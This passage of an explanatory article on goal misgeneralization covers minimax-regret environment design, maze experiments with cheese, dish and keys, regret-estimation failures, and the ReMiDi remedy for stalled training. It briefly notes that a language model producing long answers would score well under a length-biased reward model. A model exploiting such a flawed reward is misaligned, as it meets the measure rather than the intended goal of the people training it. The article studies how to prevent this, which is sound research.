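3. A policy that can see which level it is in can behave optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst regret is zero.

In the earlier example, the corner-seeking mouse stayed within the tolerance because distinguishing levels were rare in training. Under minimax regret, the program can fill training entirely with mazes in which the mouse goes to the corner and misses the cheese. The policy loses more than 0.5 on those mazes, so it is no longer acceptable. The bound doesn't depend on the original share of distinguishing levels.

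Because the proof never uses the proxy goal, it applies to any false cue and to ordinary incompetence, provided that some level in the set reveals the fault. If the program finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the loss in deployment can rise to $\varepsilon + \eta$. The paper also proves a converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable.

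Dennis and colleagues prove a related result for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. If every success receives much more reward than every failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that also succeeds wherever success is possible.

### What the theorem assumes

The training program must be able to produce levels in which the cue fails. The developer doesn't have to know which levels these are or even suspect the cue. For CoinRun, it would be enough if the generator could place the coin anywhere. If every available level has the coin at the end, choosing among them cannot help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this case may need a different approach, such as an agent that asks an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

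The reward must also be correct in these levels, which are unusual by definition. A reward that works in ordinary levels may be wrong in them. Suppose a sensor detects the mouse eating the cheese only if the cheese is in the corner. The mouse would then get no reward for finding the cheese elsewhere, so the program would measure no regret when the mouse ignored it. A reward model that favours long answers causes the same problem, because a language model that writes long answers would have little regret by that measure.

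Finally, training has to come close to a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several learners training together may not converge, so real algorithms may not reach the policy the theorem describes.

### Experiments in three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods in 13-by-13 mazes, which the agent saw as 15-by-15 grids including the outer wall. The tasks were versions of Langosco and colleagues' earlier maze experiments. The share of distinguishing levels mixed into training ranged from 0.001% to 10%. After training, each agent played 256 new distinguishing levels.

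| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained on random levels still did well in ordinary levels, so they had kept their skill. But in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, which means they had learned the wrong goal.

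The regret-based methods were robust replay and ACCEL, each tested with estimated and with exact regret. In the corner task, all four combinations learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most successful, remaining robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. At a share of 0.001%, an agent trained on random levels in the corner task would meet only about 16 distinguishing levels in 1.6 million. Once ACCEL finds such a level, it can keep it and fill its store with edited copies.

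Abdel Sadek and colleagues also counted how often each method trained the agent on distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods did so more often than random sampling, with one exception, in keys and chests. These counts support the proposed mechanism more directly than the agents' returns do, because they show that the programs were finding the levels where the two goals differ.

All methods were trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods also had to play extra levels to score them. In the first two tasks, their runs took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for random sampling. Some of their advantage might therefore come from the extra computation, but a longer run of the dish task suggests that most of it does not. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with random sampling gradually overcame the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares,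 they were still less robust after 1,500 million steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

In the dish task, the researchers also deliberately made the dish easier to learn by marking its position on six separate grids in the agent's input and the cheese's position on only one. With a single grid for each, every method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding grids for the dish made random sampling much more likely to fail but made little difference to the regret-based methods. This fits the earlier evidence that networks favour easily learned features. The 1% threshold therefore reflects how the researchers encoded the maze and is a poor guide to other tasks. In CoinRun, for instance, random sampling prevented the failure when the coin was out of place in 2% of levels.

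None of the methods was perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse for each setting and moved the cheese through every free square of a single maze. Mice trained with the better methods found the cheese in more positions, but mice that usually found it still missed it in some.

### When the estimate leads training astray

In the keys and chests task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. It selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the generator's mixture. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in the same task, so the failure came from the regret estimate.

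The distinguishing levels have only three chests, and a mouse that spends its time collecting keys seldom opens them all by chance. Suppose it has never opened more than one chest in one of these levels, and still opens one each time. Leaving discounting aside, its exact regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary level, where chests are plentiful, one lucky episode can raise the estimated regret above 0. The program then keeps the ordinary level, and ACCEL's edits fill the store with more levels like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL did worse here than plain replay, although its edits helped when regret was exact.

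Reward corrects an agent least when the agent has a firm habit, and that is also when a regret estimate based on the agent's own best results is least reliable.

### Starting with no distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add walls or move objects but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL failed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random square or swapped the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and learned the intended goals, even though the generator still produced none.

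The success depends on which features the developers let the edits change. If they know that the cheese might move, they can place it at random from the start, and random sampling then works as well. Regret-based selection is more useful when an environment has hundreds of adjustable features and nobody knows which of them the agent has mistaken for its goal. Varying all of them at random could make the informative combinations very rare, but a search guided by regret might still find them. The three mazes don't test this case, because only one or two features in each could separate the intended goal from the mistaken one.

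### When learning stalls

Some regret is unavoidable because the agent can't see everything it needs to know. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. Its best choice is to guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 and further training can't reduce it. If the other levels are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, their regret never exceeds 0.9. A program that always picks the levels with the highest regret will keep training the agent on the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

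Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapt Theorem 2 to such cases by adding a term to the bound:

$$\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \le \varepsilon + g$$

Here $g$ is the lowest achievable worst-case regret over all levels, minus the lowest regret achievable in deployment. If the agent is deployed only in ordinary mazes that a single policy can solve, $g = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. A shortcut can then survive as long as it causes less regret in every level than guessing causes in the T-mazes.

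Beukman and colleagues showed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest it has to guess, and all rewards are ten times as large. Guessing earns about −9.7 on average and the best possible reward is 10, so regret is close to 20. Regret in the levels where the correct lever is visible can never exceed 2. Robust replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely on the guessing levels. The agent failed even when it could see the correct lever, although its policy met the minimax-regret objective.

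Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels first. It then leaves the agent's behaviour in those situations unchanged, sets aside every level the agent can't tell apart from them, and looks for the highest regret in what remains. In theory, each round keeps the original guarantee and never raises the worst regret in the remaining levels. In the lever game, agents trained with ReMiDi chose correctly whenever the answer was visible. They also learned to walk in simulated robot tasks where some levels required an action the robot had no way of knowing. On the four-legged robot, ReMiDi averaged 257, compared with −50 for robust replay.

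Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause stalling, and say that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to imperfections in current estimates of regret. Better estimates would have helped in keys and chests, but they could also make a program concentrate more on regret that training cannot remove. ReMiDi is also limited in practice because it requires knowing which sequences of observations each level could produce.

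### Larger worlds

The evidence that choosing levels by regret prevents shortcuts comes mainly from small mazes, where a computer can calculate the best possible return. More complex worlds offer many more situations, but the best return is much harder to find. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats exact regret as intractable in such worlds and instead selects levels by learnability, which is high when the agent sometimes solves a level but has not mastered it.

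Learnability does not use the stored best returns that misdirected ACCEL, but it could overlook a firmly learned shortcut. If the mouse always goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese, its success rate in a distinguishing maze is zero, the same as in an unsolvable one. The program would not favor that maze until the mouse began to find the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a way to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

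*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design from choosing levels alone to choosing tasks and levels together. This could help with the shortcut Xing and colleagues found, in which robots inferred their task from the camera view. A program could search for pairings of task and scene in which the robot carried out the wrong task, though it would still need a reward that depended on completing the assigned task.

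Levels can also come from a learned world model, a network that predicts how an environment would respond to the agent's actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list such models among the possible sources of training situations. A world model could produce far more varied scenes than a maze generator, but it learns from recordings and might pick up their correlations. If the cheese was in the corner in every recording, the model may never generate it anywhere else, or may predict the wrong reward when it does. The agent would then train in many worlds without meeting one in which its shortcut failed.
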